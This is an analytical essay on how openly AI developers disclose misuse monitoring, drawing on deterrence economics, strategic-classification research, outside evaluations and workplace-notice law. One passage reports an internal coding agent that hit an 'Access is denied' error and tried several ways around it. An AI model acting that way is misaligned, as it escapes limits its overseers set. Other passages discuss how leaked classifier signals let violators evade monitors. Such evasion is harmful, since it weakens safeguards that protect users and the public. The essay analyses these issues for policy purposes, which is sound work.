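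Kerckhoffs's principle suits ciphers because their security depends mainly on keeping the key secret. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so even an attacker who knows the method cannot feasibly try them all. If a key leaks, its owners can replace it in seconds and keep using the same cipher. Publishing the method also lets outside experts look for flaws before an attacker finds them.

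A classifier has no such key. Its developer wants to hide the boundary between what it flags and what it lets through, and that boundary is the method itself. If a threshold leaks, the developer can move it, but only by blocking more harmless work or letting more harmful requests through. Training a new classifier takes time, and the new one will probably draw a similar boundary, because harmful requests will still have the same things in common. The boundary is also harder to protect than a key, because each decision the classifier makes shows which side of the boundary one request fell on. A good cipher reveals nothing useful about its key, however many messages it encrypts.

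Part of Kerckhoffs's advice still applies to classifiers. A leak does less damage if a system has few secrets and they are easy to replace. Anthropic's wide margin around Fable 5's safeguards also limits the damage from a leak.

Random selection comes closest to a replaceable key. A developer can publish the rate at which its staff sample sessions for review but keep the selected sessions secret. If this week's selection leaks, next week's will be different. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about tax, where a partly random audit policy leaves every taxpayer uncertain whether they will be audited, even if the whole policy is public. The accountancy firm's clients likewise know that its auditors will test a sample of invoices, but not which ones.

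### Should a developer announce where its reviewers look?

Human reviewers are scarce, so a developer has to decide where to use them and whether to announce where. Lazear (2006) analysed a similar choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, using police who try to deter speeding as a model for how schools should set tests.

Suppose a violation is worth 20 to the person who commits it, the penalty is 100, and reviewers can read 10% of cases. If they choose cases at random, a violator faces an expected penalty of 10 (10% of 100). This is less than the 20 the violation is worth, so secret random review would not deter it.

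Now suppose the developer announces that it will choose all cases for review from a particular 40%. The chance of review within that group rises to 25%, because reviewers can read 10 cases in every 100 and now choose them from 40. The expected penalty there is 25, so violations in the group stop. They continue in the unreviewed 60%, but the developer has deterred more people than before with the same staff.

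More generally, if reviewers can read a share *r* of all cases and concentrate on an announced share *s*, they deter violations in that group when

(*r* / *s*) × penalty > gain from a violation.

With the figures above, *s* can be anything below 50%, so the developer could protect nearly half of all cases. To protect all of them, it would need to read more than 20%.

The answer reverses once the developer has enough reviewers. If they can read 30% of cases, random review makes the expected penalty for a violation 30 in any case, which is enough to deter violations, provided that nobody knows which cases the reviewers will choose. Announcing that they will review only a particular 40% of cases would raise the expected penalty in those cases to 75, more than is needed for deterrence, and leave the other 60% unprotected.

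For the same reason, Lazear recommended telling students exactly what a test will cover when learning is hard for them. If the incentive were spread over the whole subject, it would be too weak to get them to study. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) reached a related conclusion about police in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showing that irregular periods of unusually heavy policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime.

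A developer with few reviewers could apply this by announcing that a person investigates every account flagged for biological risks, while automated systems handle most other flags. Grouping accounts by subject makes sense because violators cannot easily switch groups. Drivers who know where the police are can speed on another road, but someone who wants help with a pathogen has to ask about it. This simple version counts every violation equally, so the developer should also choose the subjects where misuse would do the most harm.

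Deterrence works only if the penalty matters to the person caught. A thief using an employee's stolen credentials loses little when the developer bans the account. If the thief loses 5 from the ban and gains 20 from the misuse, the misuse is worthwhile even if detection is certain. Announcing the review will therefore not deter the thief, though the review may still limit the damage by getting the account closed.

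Lazear's argument does not settle what to disclose about automated monitors, because a monitor that reads everything has no scarce attention to allocate. Detection depends on whether it recognises violations when it reads them. If it catches 90% of violations and each one caught leads to a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 90, and the developer loses nothing by announcing that it monitors every session. Announcing the signals the monitor looks for could weaken it. Drivers who know where the radar is still have to slow down there, but people who know a monitor's signals might be able to continue without being detected. If the monitor still read everything but caught only 15% of violations, the expected penalty would fall to 15 and violations would be worthwhile again.

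Human review can become the bottleneck again once violations have been flagged. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of violations, only a person can impose a penalty, and reviewers read one flag in ten. A violation then has a 9% chance of being penalized, which is too low to deter anybody in the example. A developer in this position has Lazear's original problem and might do better to announce which flags its staff always read.

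Many automated safeguards don't depend on deterrence. A classifier that blocks a harmful answer prevents the harm whether or not the user expected it to. Deterrence also does little to prevent mistakes, such as an agent sending a file to the wrong address.

### When a hidden rule harms the institution that hides it

Honest people also adapt to rules, and they may adapt badly if they cannot see the rule. In computer science, strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change what they present to get a favourable result. Most of this research assumes that people know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when they have to guess it from other people's results.

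A simple version of their model shows how a small error in the guess can do great damage. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anybody with a true credit score of 60 or more. It knows that applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points through tricks such as holding extra credit cards, so it sets the cutoff at 70. If the cutoff is public, everybody with a true score of 60 or more can reach it and nobody below 60 can, so the bank gets every decision right.

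Now the bank hides the bar and applicants guess that it is 68. Those with true scores between 60 and 68 raise them only to 68, and those between 68 and 70 see no need to raise theirs. The bank refuses them all, so a guess only two points too low denies a loan to every qualified applicant with a true score below 70. A guess of 72 would do less damage. Only applicants between 60 and 62 would miss out on a loan, because they would think the bar was out of reach and not try.

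Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in mistakes the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when people respond to the real rule.

If the price is positive, the institution would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

The researchers measured how much keeping a lending rule secret raised the lender's error rate, using 20,222 real loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They simulated how applicants would change features such as their number of credit inquiries after seeing some other people's results. When applicants had seen few results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. About half of the creditworthy applicants lost loans they would have received under a public rule. After each applicant had seen 4,096 results, the increase was still about 4 points. Applicants with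 few social connections were at a disadvantage because they had fewer results to learn from.

Outsiders may still discover a rule that is kept secret. Ghalme and colleagues quote a warning from an earlier paper by Moritz Hardt and others that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem" because outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret scoring method of SCHUFA, a credit agency.

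Something similar could happen at the accountancy firm. After a biology classifier flags the agent's work for the biotechnology client, staff may guess that the client's description of its laboratory caused the flag, and leave it out next time. If they guessed wrong, the flags will continue and the agent will write a worse tax claim because it knows less about the research. A large company could ask its contacts at the developer or compare cases across hundreds of teams, but a small firm, like the poorly connected loan applicants, probably could not. It would benefit from general guidance on common causes of false positives, such as Anthropic's advice about templates that ask a model for its internal reasoning.

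The results for loans don't justify publishing a misuse classifier's thresholds, though, because Ghalme and colleagues count every mistake equally. Suppose that publishing a rule would prevent 20 false positives in 10,000 sessions but let through two more harmful sessions. There would be 18 fewer mistakes, so publishing would be better by their measure. But if one of those two sessions led to a serious attack, most people would think the developer should have kept the rule secret.

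The price of opacity can also be negative, because people's wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the rule's own mistakes. In the main model, the institution designs its rule for people who know it. An institution that could predict people's guesses could instead design the rule around them and avoid much of the problem. AI developers may be able to do some of this, since they see how customers rewrite requests after a refusal.

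### Checking what developers keep secret

If a developer withholds its thresholds and detailed miss rates, customers have to trust that the monitor works as described unless a third party can check it. California requires developers to mark and explain redactions in their safety documents, but a reader cannot tell from the explanation whether the redacted passage would have changed the conclusion.

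The main solution in 2026 is to show the material to outsiders who agree to keep parts of it confidential. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So in October it began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to its own employees'.

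The terms on which outside evaluators can publish matter as much as their access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what was removed. Only METR has these terms so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, does narrower reviews and needs the company's approval before it publishes. A customer who reads that "independent experts" have checked a safeguard would need to know which arrangement applied.

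Developers had already been sharing confidential documents with outside reviewers. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the company's redactions in its findings. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report, as well as answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence the public could not see.

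Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the report. METR states that, except where it says otherwise in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers cannot see the redacted information, but this assurance comes from an outside organization.

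OpenAI has been slower to give outsiders broad access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the voluntary accord it and other companies signed at the White House in September.

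All of these arrangements depend on the developers' cooperation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they examine. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, directly, and the two already had a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued against significant business ties of this kind. A right to outside review may also go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August risk report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

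Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Such fear would make any outside review less reliable.

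The accountancy firm gets only limited reassurance from this work, because METR's pilot examined the risk from agents that AI companies use internally, not from agents that work for customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo Research wants to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the argument, but an operator would ask the same questions. An evaluator could publish answers to both without revealing a threshold.

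An evaluator would find it harder to confirm a false-positive rate. METR's access to Anthropic excludes customer data, so its staff cannot review flagged conversations to see how many were harmless. Customers that investigate their own flags under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could provide some of this data by publishing how many flags were mistakes.

#### Commitments that people can check later

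Kroll and colleagues describe a way to vouch for a secret rule with less need to trust an evaluator. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment by running a calculation on the file containing its rule and publishing the result, a short code that reveals nothing about the file. Later it can give the file and a matching digital key to a court or an auditor, who can confirm that the developer has not changed the rule since publishing the code.

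Suppose a developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its suspension rules in March and suspends an accountancy firm in May. The firm suspects that the developer held it to a stricter threshold than others. An arbitrator could open the commitment and check the decision against the March rules without showing them to the firm or the public. The developer could also commit in advance to the random numbers that select sessions for human review. A client whose tax return a reviewer had read could then get confirmation that it was selected at random.

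A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let anybody check that a decision followed the developer's rule without ever seeing the rule or the data it was applied to. The developer would make separate commitments to the rule, the data in a case and the decision, and then prove mathematically that applying the rule to that data produces that decision.

A developer can still refuse to open a commitment, so someone needs the power to demand it or to presume that the developer broke its rule. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some uses, and a proof covering a large AI model would probably take far more computation than the monitoring itself. The methods also can't show that the rule is a good one, only that the developer followed it. For example, a biology classifier that keeps interrupting the same employee may be following its rule exactly.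 Kim (2017) objected in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code.

AI developers clearly used outside evaluators and confidential papers in 2026. It is unclear whether any of them used cryptographic commitments for their monitors.

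## What does notice achieve when employees are monitored?

Employers listened to staff telephone calls and read staff email long before anyone deployed an AI agent, so lawmakers, courts and psychologists have had decades to study what happens when employees know about it. Notice can serve five purposes:

- Respect: people should know who is watching them, whatever they do with the knowledge.
- Deterrence: employees who expect to be caught may break fewer rules.
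- Fairness: employees who know the rules in advance may be readier to accept monitoring and the decisions based on it.
- A chance to object: nobody can challenge monitoring they haven't heard of.
- Legal cover: an employer that gave notice is in a stronger position if an employee sues.

These purposes can conflict. Posting a sign about a camera that doesn't work may deter a thief, but it shows no respect for the people who read the sign. A notice that the employer may read any email at any time gives the employer good legal protection, but it leaves an employee with almost nothing specific to object to.

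### Written notice in three US states

Suppose the accountancy firm reads its employees' email, with no AI agent involved. In New York, it must give each affected employee a written notice on hiring, get the employee to acknowledge it, and post it where staff can easily see it. Section 52-c of the state's Civil Rights Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022), also requires the notice to say that the firm may monitor employees' calls, email and internet use "at any and all times and by any lawful means".

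A firm that reads every employee message can give the same notice as a firm that has never read one. Neither has to explain why it monitors, who reads the results, how long it keeps them or what happens to an employee whose email causes concern.

Section 705 of the Delaware Code's *Employment Practices* lets an employer either show a notice each day an employee uses its email or internet service, or give a single notice that the employee acknowledges. The employer chooses the wording, but the notice must cover its monitoring "policies or activities". An employer could therefore describe its actual monitoring, though a general policy would also be enough.

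Connecticut has required notice since 1998 and replaced its statute this year. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026), in force since 1 October, requires employers to disclose the types of monitoring they may use and the specific places on their premises where it may happen. The old statute required them to disclose only the types. A sample notice from the Connecticut Department of Labor, written before the change, is a list of boxes to tick, one of them for cameras "including hidden cameras". Under the old statute, an employer could therefore comply by saying that it might use hidden cameras, without saying where.

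A Connecticut employer can still keep the location of monitoring secret if it has reasonable grounds to monitor for security and employee safety. It can skip the notice if it reasonably believes that employees are breaking the law, violating someone's legal rights or creating a hostile workplace, and that monitoring may produce evidence. But it must give anyone hired since October, before they start work, a plain-language statement of the prohibited activities it may monitor without notice. New employees therefore learn that secret monitoring is possible and what could lead to it, but not whether it is happening.

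New York and Delaware exempt software from these notice rules if it manages the type or volume of email or internet traffic, doesn't target a particular person, and serves only to maintain or protect the computer system. The accountancy firm need not give notice of its spam filter, but the exemption would not cover software that picked out one employee's messages.

The penalties are small. A first offence in New York or Connecticut costs at most $500, and a third at most $3,000. Delaware charges $100 per violation, which would total $20,000 for the accountancy firm if a court counted each of its 200 employees as a separate violation. Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) lists California, Maine and New Jersey among the other states that require some form of notice, acknowledgement or consent.

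### Advance notice under European human rights law

European judges have required more of a notice. *Bărbulescu v. Romania* concerned a man who had set up a Yahoo Messenger account on his employer's instructions to answer customers' questions. His employer banned personal use of its equipment. Over nine days in July 2007, it recorded his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée. It then presented him with a 45-page transcript and later dismissed him.

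Telling employees that personal messages are forbidden does not tell them that somebody will read those messages. Bărbulescu, an employee in Romania, had signed his employer's ban on personal messages. He had also signed a notice reporting that a colleague had lost their job for breaking it, but the Romanian courts never established whether he signed the notice before the recording began. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights held that neither document was enough, because he did not appear to have known in advance how far the monitoring would go, or that his employer might read what he wrote.

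The court gave national judges six factors to weigh in such cases:

- whether the employer gave notice, normally in advance and clear about the nature of the monitoring
- how intrusive the monitoring was, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, and how many people saw the results
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
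- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its declared purpose
- what safeguards the employee had

One of those safeguards is that the employer should not be able to read messages unless it has warned employees that it might. A warning alone is not enough, because the other five factors still apply. The court added that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It ruled against Romania for failing to protect Bărbulescu, and it left states wide discretion over how to regulate employers.

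Two years later, in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered when an employer can monitor employees without telling them. A supermarket that was losing stock installed visible cameras at its entrances and exits, told staff about them, and hid others pointing at the checkouts. After ten days it had footage of several employees stealing, and dismissed them.

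The court accepted this by fourteen votes to three. The supermarket had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct by several people acting together, its losses were large, the filming was brief and in a public area, and telling any of the staff might have defeated its purpose. But the court held that only an "overriding requirement" to protect significant public or private interests can justify a lack of notice, and that the slightest suspicion of theft is not enough. The *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges De Gaetano, Yudkivska and Grozev* (2019) argues that the Spanish courts failed to strike a fair balance, given that Spanish law already required advance notice of cameras.

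Partial notice also counted in the employees' favour. Because the supermarket had told them about some cameras, the court found that they could reasonably expect the supermarket not to film them elsewhere without telling them. An employer that describes only part of its monitoring may therefore mislead staff about the rest.

### Explanation, consultation and consent

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires employers to explain their monitoring. Its guidance *Employment practices and data protection*, published in October 2023, uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what the regulator expects unless an employer has a good reason to do otherwise.

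According to the ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, employers must tell workers what information they collect and how, and inform them of any changes. If monitoring is meant to enforce a policy, the policy should set out the nature, purpose and extent of the monitoring. Employers should ask workers or their representatives for their views at an early stage. Practice must match policy, so an employer that bans personal calls but usually overlooks them can't use the ban to justify monitoring. Describing excessive monitoring in a policy doesn't make it lawful.

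Workers can object to monitoring if the employer's legal basis is its "legitimate interests", a common basis under data protection law, but they must give reasons specific to their situation. The employer can refuse if it has compelling grounds that override the worker's interests. If it refuses, it must tell the worker, who can complain to the regulator or go to court.

The ICO allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct where a warning would prejudice the investigation. Senior management should authorise it, and it should be narrowly targeted and as short as possible. The employer should already have explained in its policies when covert monitoring might take place. Like Connecticut's statement to new hires, this gives staff standing notice that secret monitoring is possible without revealing any particular use of it. The guidance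 also gives an example where secrecy isn't needed. After thefts from a changing room, an employer films the door from outside and puts up signs, which narrows the list of suspects and may discourage the thief.

In Germany, an employer may need agreement as well as notice. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives a works council, the body employees elect to represent them, a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The resulting agreement can specify which data the employer collects, who may see it and whether managers can use it for discipline. Section 87 doesn't list what employees must be told, and it doesn't apply to staff without a works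 council, which most small German businesses lack.

Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2017 that a web developer had not consented to monitoring by failing to object to his employer's notice. The employer had announced by email that it would log all internet traffic and use of its systems, and invited anyone who disagreed to say so within a week. It then installed a keylogger, which recorded every keystroke on the developer's computer and took regular screenshots. The court also held that the employer could not use the results to justify dismissing him, because it had no concrete suspicion when it installed the program.

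The EU's Platform Work Directive contains the most detailed list of required disclosures. The directive covers work that people find through apps, such as food delivery, taxi driving, cleaning and translation. Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) requires platforms to disclose that they use automated monitoring, which data and actions it covers, its aim, how it works towards that aim, and who receives the data. For automated decisions, platforms must also tell workers the main parameters, their relative importance and the grounds for suspending an account. Platforms must provide this information in writing by the first working day and before any change that affects working conditions. Workers' representatives get a fuller version. These rules do not require a platform to publish its complete scoring formula.

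The EU's directive on gig work forbids some monitoring no matter how well a platform explains it. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) lists bans on monitoring private conversations, tracking workers off duty and predicting whether they will join a union. The directive also gives workers the right to have a person review significant decisions and the right to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

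Most of the estimated 43 million platform workers in the EU can't yet use these rights against a platform, because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four missed the deadline. The Hungarian news site 444 lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). According to Human Rights Watch, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

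| Rule | What the employer or platform must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| New York | That it may monitor calls, email and internet use at any time | Whether it does, why, and who reads the results |
| Delaware | Its monitoring policies or activities | Purpose, storage period, consequences |
| Connecticut | Types and places of monitoring; for new hires, what it may monitor without notice | Purpose and readers; the place, on security grounds; all advance notice, on reasonable suspicion |
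| European Court of Human Rights | The nature and extent of monitoring, before it starts | Advance notice, if an overriding interest requires secrecy |
| UK | What it collects, how and why | Covert monitoring of suspected serious wrongdoing, while it lasts |
| Germany, with a works council | Whatever the agreement and data protection law require | Depends on the agreement |
| Platform Work Directive | Data, actions, aims, methods, recipients, main parameters of decisions | The full scoring formula |

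### Separating notice from monitoring

Measuring the effect of notice requires monitoring two groups in the same way and telling only one of them. Most studies instead compare people who know they are monitored with people who are not monitored, so the difference between the groups combines the effect of monitoring with the effect of knowing about it.

Two large reviews pool studies of this kind. One of them, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), combined 70 independent samples and measured each relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied (−0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11), and performed no better (−0.01). If half of all employees were monitored and half were highly stressed,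 a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 56% of monitored employees were highly stressed, compared with about 44% of the others.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that monitoring raised stress whatever form it took. Employees had more positive attitudes, though, where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. That comparison is mostly between different studies and workplaces, so the difference in attitudes may partly arise because employers that explain their monitoring also treat staff better in other ways.

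These results support keeping monitoring secret only if employees never find out, since they can't feel stressed by monitoring they don't know about. They will find out if the employer disciplines anyone based on what it saw. The supermarket staff in Spain learned about the hidden cameras when they lost their jobs. Whether notice leaves employees better off therefore depends partly on how they react when they discover undisclosed monitoring.

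### Fairness

*Watching the Detectives* (Hovorka-Mead, Ross and colleagues, 2002) is one of the few studies to vary notice itself. It compared students in seasonal jobs whose employer had told them in advance about electronic monitoring with students who had received no warning. The warned students considered the procedure fairer. This is the most direct evidence that notice improves perceived fairness, but it comes from students in temporary work. People who depend on a job for years may react more strongly to secret monitoring, or may feel less free to complain about it.

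People don't always welcome more notice of monitoring. Stanton and Barnes-Farrell (1996), in *Effects of electronic performance monitoring on personal control, task satisfaction, and task performance*, had 108 people work in a simulated office. Those who knew exactly when they were being monitored felt less in control of their work than those who did not, possibly because a constant signal kept reminding them that somebody was watching. This evidence applies to continuous indicators, not to standing notices or event notices.

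The reason an employer gives for monitoring can also matter. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In the largest, 814 participants imagined working in a call centre. Those told that an algorithm would monitor them expected less autonomy and were more inclined to resist than those told that a person would. Both reactions were weaker when participants read that the algorithm's purpose was to help them develop rather than evaluate them. The experiment measured reactions to an imagined job, so it can't show how long the benefit would last if the employer later used the data to dismiss someone.

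Together, the experiments provide stronger evidence that notice serves fairness than that it serves any other practical purpose. They also suggest that the content of a notice matters, which is a problem for New York's standard wording because it gives no reason for the monitoring.

### Deterrence

The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Siegel and colleagues found slightly more rule-breaking and other counterproductive behaviour among monitored employees, with a correlation of 0.09. Monitoring may provoke misbehaviour, or employers may monitor more closely where misbehaviour is already a problem.

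Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations in *Stripped of Agency*. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions or stealing office equipment. They then gave about 200 other employees a set of tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and the half who were told that they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the other half.

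The researchers attribute the effect to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct and leaving it to whoever is watching to keep them in line. The effect was weaker among employees who felt that their employer treated them fairly. The experiment varied what participants were told, so it is evidence about announcing surveillance. But it had no secretly monitored group, so it can't show whether an employer that already monitors would do better by not telling employees.

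Other studies found that monitoring reduced dishonesty when it was aimed at a particular offence. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, followed 392 restaurants in five companies as they adopted software that flagged transactions that suggested staff theft. Theft fell, by about 22% according to an early version of the study, and productivity rose. Most of the improvement came from employees changing their behaviour, not from the companies replacing them. The study compared restaurants before and after adoption, so it could not isolate the effect of announcing the monitoring.

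*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) came closer to testing employees' beliefs. Fundraisers at a chain of call centres earned more if they reported more pledges, which tempted them to invent some. The company rang back some of the supposed donors to check. Without telling the fundraisers, the researchers varied how many of the false claims the company appeared to catch. A significant share of employees cheated more when they seemed less likely to be caught, but many did not respond. Whether employees responded was related to how they felt the company treated them.

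The fundraisers had no announcement to guide them, so they judged the risk from what happened after false claims. This suggests that a notice will stop deterring people if they see that nothing follows from breaking the rules. It also suggests that a general warning such as New York's is a poor deterrent, since employees can't tell from it which conduct the employer checks or how likely they are to be caught. The evidence therefore supports deterrence only when the monitoring detects a specific offence and employees believe that detection has consequences.

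### The chance to object

Employees benefit more from having a say over monitoring than from being told about it. In Stanton and Barnes-Farrell's simulated office, participants who could delay or prevent monitoring felt more in control and performed better. In a laboratory experiment, Alge (2001, *Effects of computer surveillance on perceptions of privacy and procedural justice*) found that people considered monitoring fairer and less invasive when they had some input into it, and when it covered only relevant work.

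Notice is necessary for any of this, but the studies don't show that it is enough. New York's statute gives employees no right to refuse monitoring, ask for reasons or have the results reviewed. In practice, an employee can acknowledge the notice or look for another job, and leaving helps only if other employers behave differently. In Germany, a works council can delay a new system until the employer negotiates. The UK's right to object lies between the two, because the employer must consider the objection but may override it.

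People seem to care whether a job they might take is monitored. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK* reports a survey by the UK regulator in which 70% of people said they would find monitoring by their employer intrusive, and fewer than one in five would feel comfortable taking a new job if they knew it involved surveillance. Advance notice could therefore affect people's decisions, though people who need work may not act as they said they would in a survey. The survey also found that 19% believed an employer had monitored them, but this figure leaves out anyone who was monitored without knowing it.

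### Legal cover and respect

Court rulings are better evidence than experiments on whether notice protects employers. The European Court of Human Rights' *Surveillance at workplace* (2022) describes two cases with opposite results. In *Copland v. the United Kingdom*, a college monitored an assistant's telephone, email and internet use without warning her. The court held that the lack of warning gave her a reasonable expectation of privacy. She won because no UK law at the time regulated such monitoring. A Portuguese sales representative lost his case in 2022. He knew that his employer had installed a GPS tracker in his company car to check the distances he drove, and the Portuguese court had relied only on the distance data.

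Notice probably helped the Portuguese employer, but so did the narrow use of the data. The German employer in the keylogger case had announced some of its monitoring and still lost. In Europe, then, notice only partly protects an employer, and it protects less the further the monitoring goes beyond what staff were told. A broad notice protects a US employer more. If the employer states in writing that it may read everything, an employee will struggle to argue later that a message was private.

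Respect is the one purpose of notice that doesn't depend on results. If a study found that secret monitoring caused no stress and caught more thieves, an employee could still reasonably complain that the employer had treated them as someone who didn't need to know. The European Court of Human Rights called the right to information "fundamental in nature", particularly at work, because employers have so much power over their staff. French law applies this idea to individual searches. According to the court, an employer there may open work files on an employee's computer, but may open files marked as personal only in the employee's presence. The employee's presence may not change what the employer finds, but it lets the employee see what the employer reads.

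## Which employee-notice practices carry over to AI agents?

An employer that reads staff email usually watches, notifies and disciplines the same person. With an AI agent, the party being monitored, the party owed notice and the party held responsible can differ. At the accountancy firm, the developer's monitor checks the agent but also reads the employee's instructions and the client's files. If the agent sends a payroll file to a stranger, the firm is responsible, and the people on the payroll are harmed.

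| | Employer reads staff email | Developer monitors the firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is in question? | The employee's | The agent's, and sometimes the employee's |
| Whose data does the monitor read? | The employee's and their correspondents' | The employee's, the client's and that of people in the client's files |
| Who normally gets notice? | The employee | The firm |
| Who pays for a mistaken flag? | The employee | The employee whose work stops, the client whose file a stranger may read, the firm if it loses access |
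| Who suffers if nobody catches a real problem? | Usually the employer | Mostly clients and people in their files |

Employee monitoring already involves a similar division. An employer that reads an inbox also reads what outsiders wrote, and Northridge Law, summarising the UK regulator's guidance, notes that employers should consider everyone their monitoring captures, including members of a worker's household. Outsiders are incidental to most email monitoring, but in the accountancy firm's agent sessions, outsiders' payslips and tax returns may be most of what the monitor reads.

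### Whom each purpose of notice serves

Respect is a reason to notify employees about monitoring, and it applies to everyone whose data a monitor reads, because a person's claim to know doesn't depend on working for the company. Clients should therefore be told in advance that a flag could lead a person to see their data, such as a tax return. They don't need notice of every scan, because a monitor that clears a file and moves on resembles a spam filter, and spam filters have scanned clients' email for years without anyone notifying them.

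Announcing surveillance can deter a user who might misuse the agent, but it can also provoke misconduct, as it did in one of the workplace experiments. Warning employees can't deter mistakes that the agent makes, but telling them about flags lets them correct the agent's instructions. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round it before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. Whoever writes an agent's instructions therefore needs to hear about its flags, even if nobody suspects that person of misconduct.

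The fairness reason for giving notice applies less easily to employees who use agents. An employee who knows the firm's rule against emailing payroll files to strangers can follow it, but may not be able to predict that an agent will break it. A fair notice would explain how the firm divides responsibility. For example, employees might be responsible for what they asked the agent to do or approved, but not for steps it took on its own. Employees could then blame the agent for everything, but the firm could often check that excuse against the log of their instructions.

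The chance to object mostly benefits the operator, which can negotiate with the developer or choose another model. A client can ask the firm to keep its files away from the agent. An employee can complain to the firm, but the firm can't switch off the developer's monitor for one person. The people on a client's payroll will probably never hear that there is anything to object to.

An operator can object to human review only if it learns that the review took place. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that gives eligible customers a record whenever the company's staff manually view their prompts or responses. The record arrives within two business days and identifies the department and the reason, but not the person. A firm that kept its own message identifiers could work out which client's file the staff viewed and tell the client. The service covers the API and Claude Code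 when it runs on an API key. It doesn't cover Claude Enterprise seats or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, so accountants are more likely than programmers to go without it. The service records only human access, so automated systems may have read all of a customer's prompts and responses even if the record is empty.

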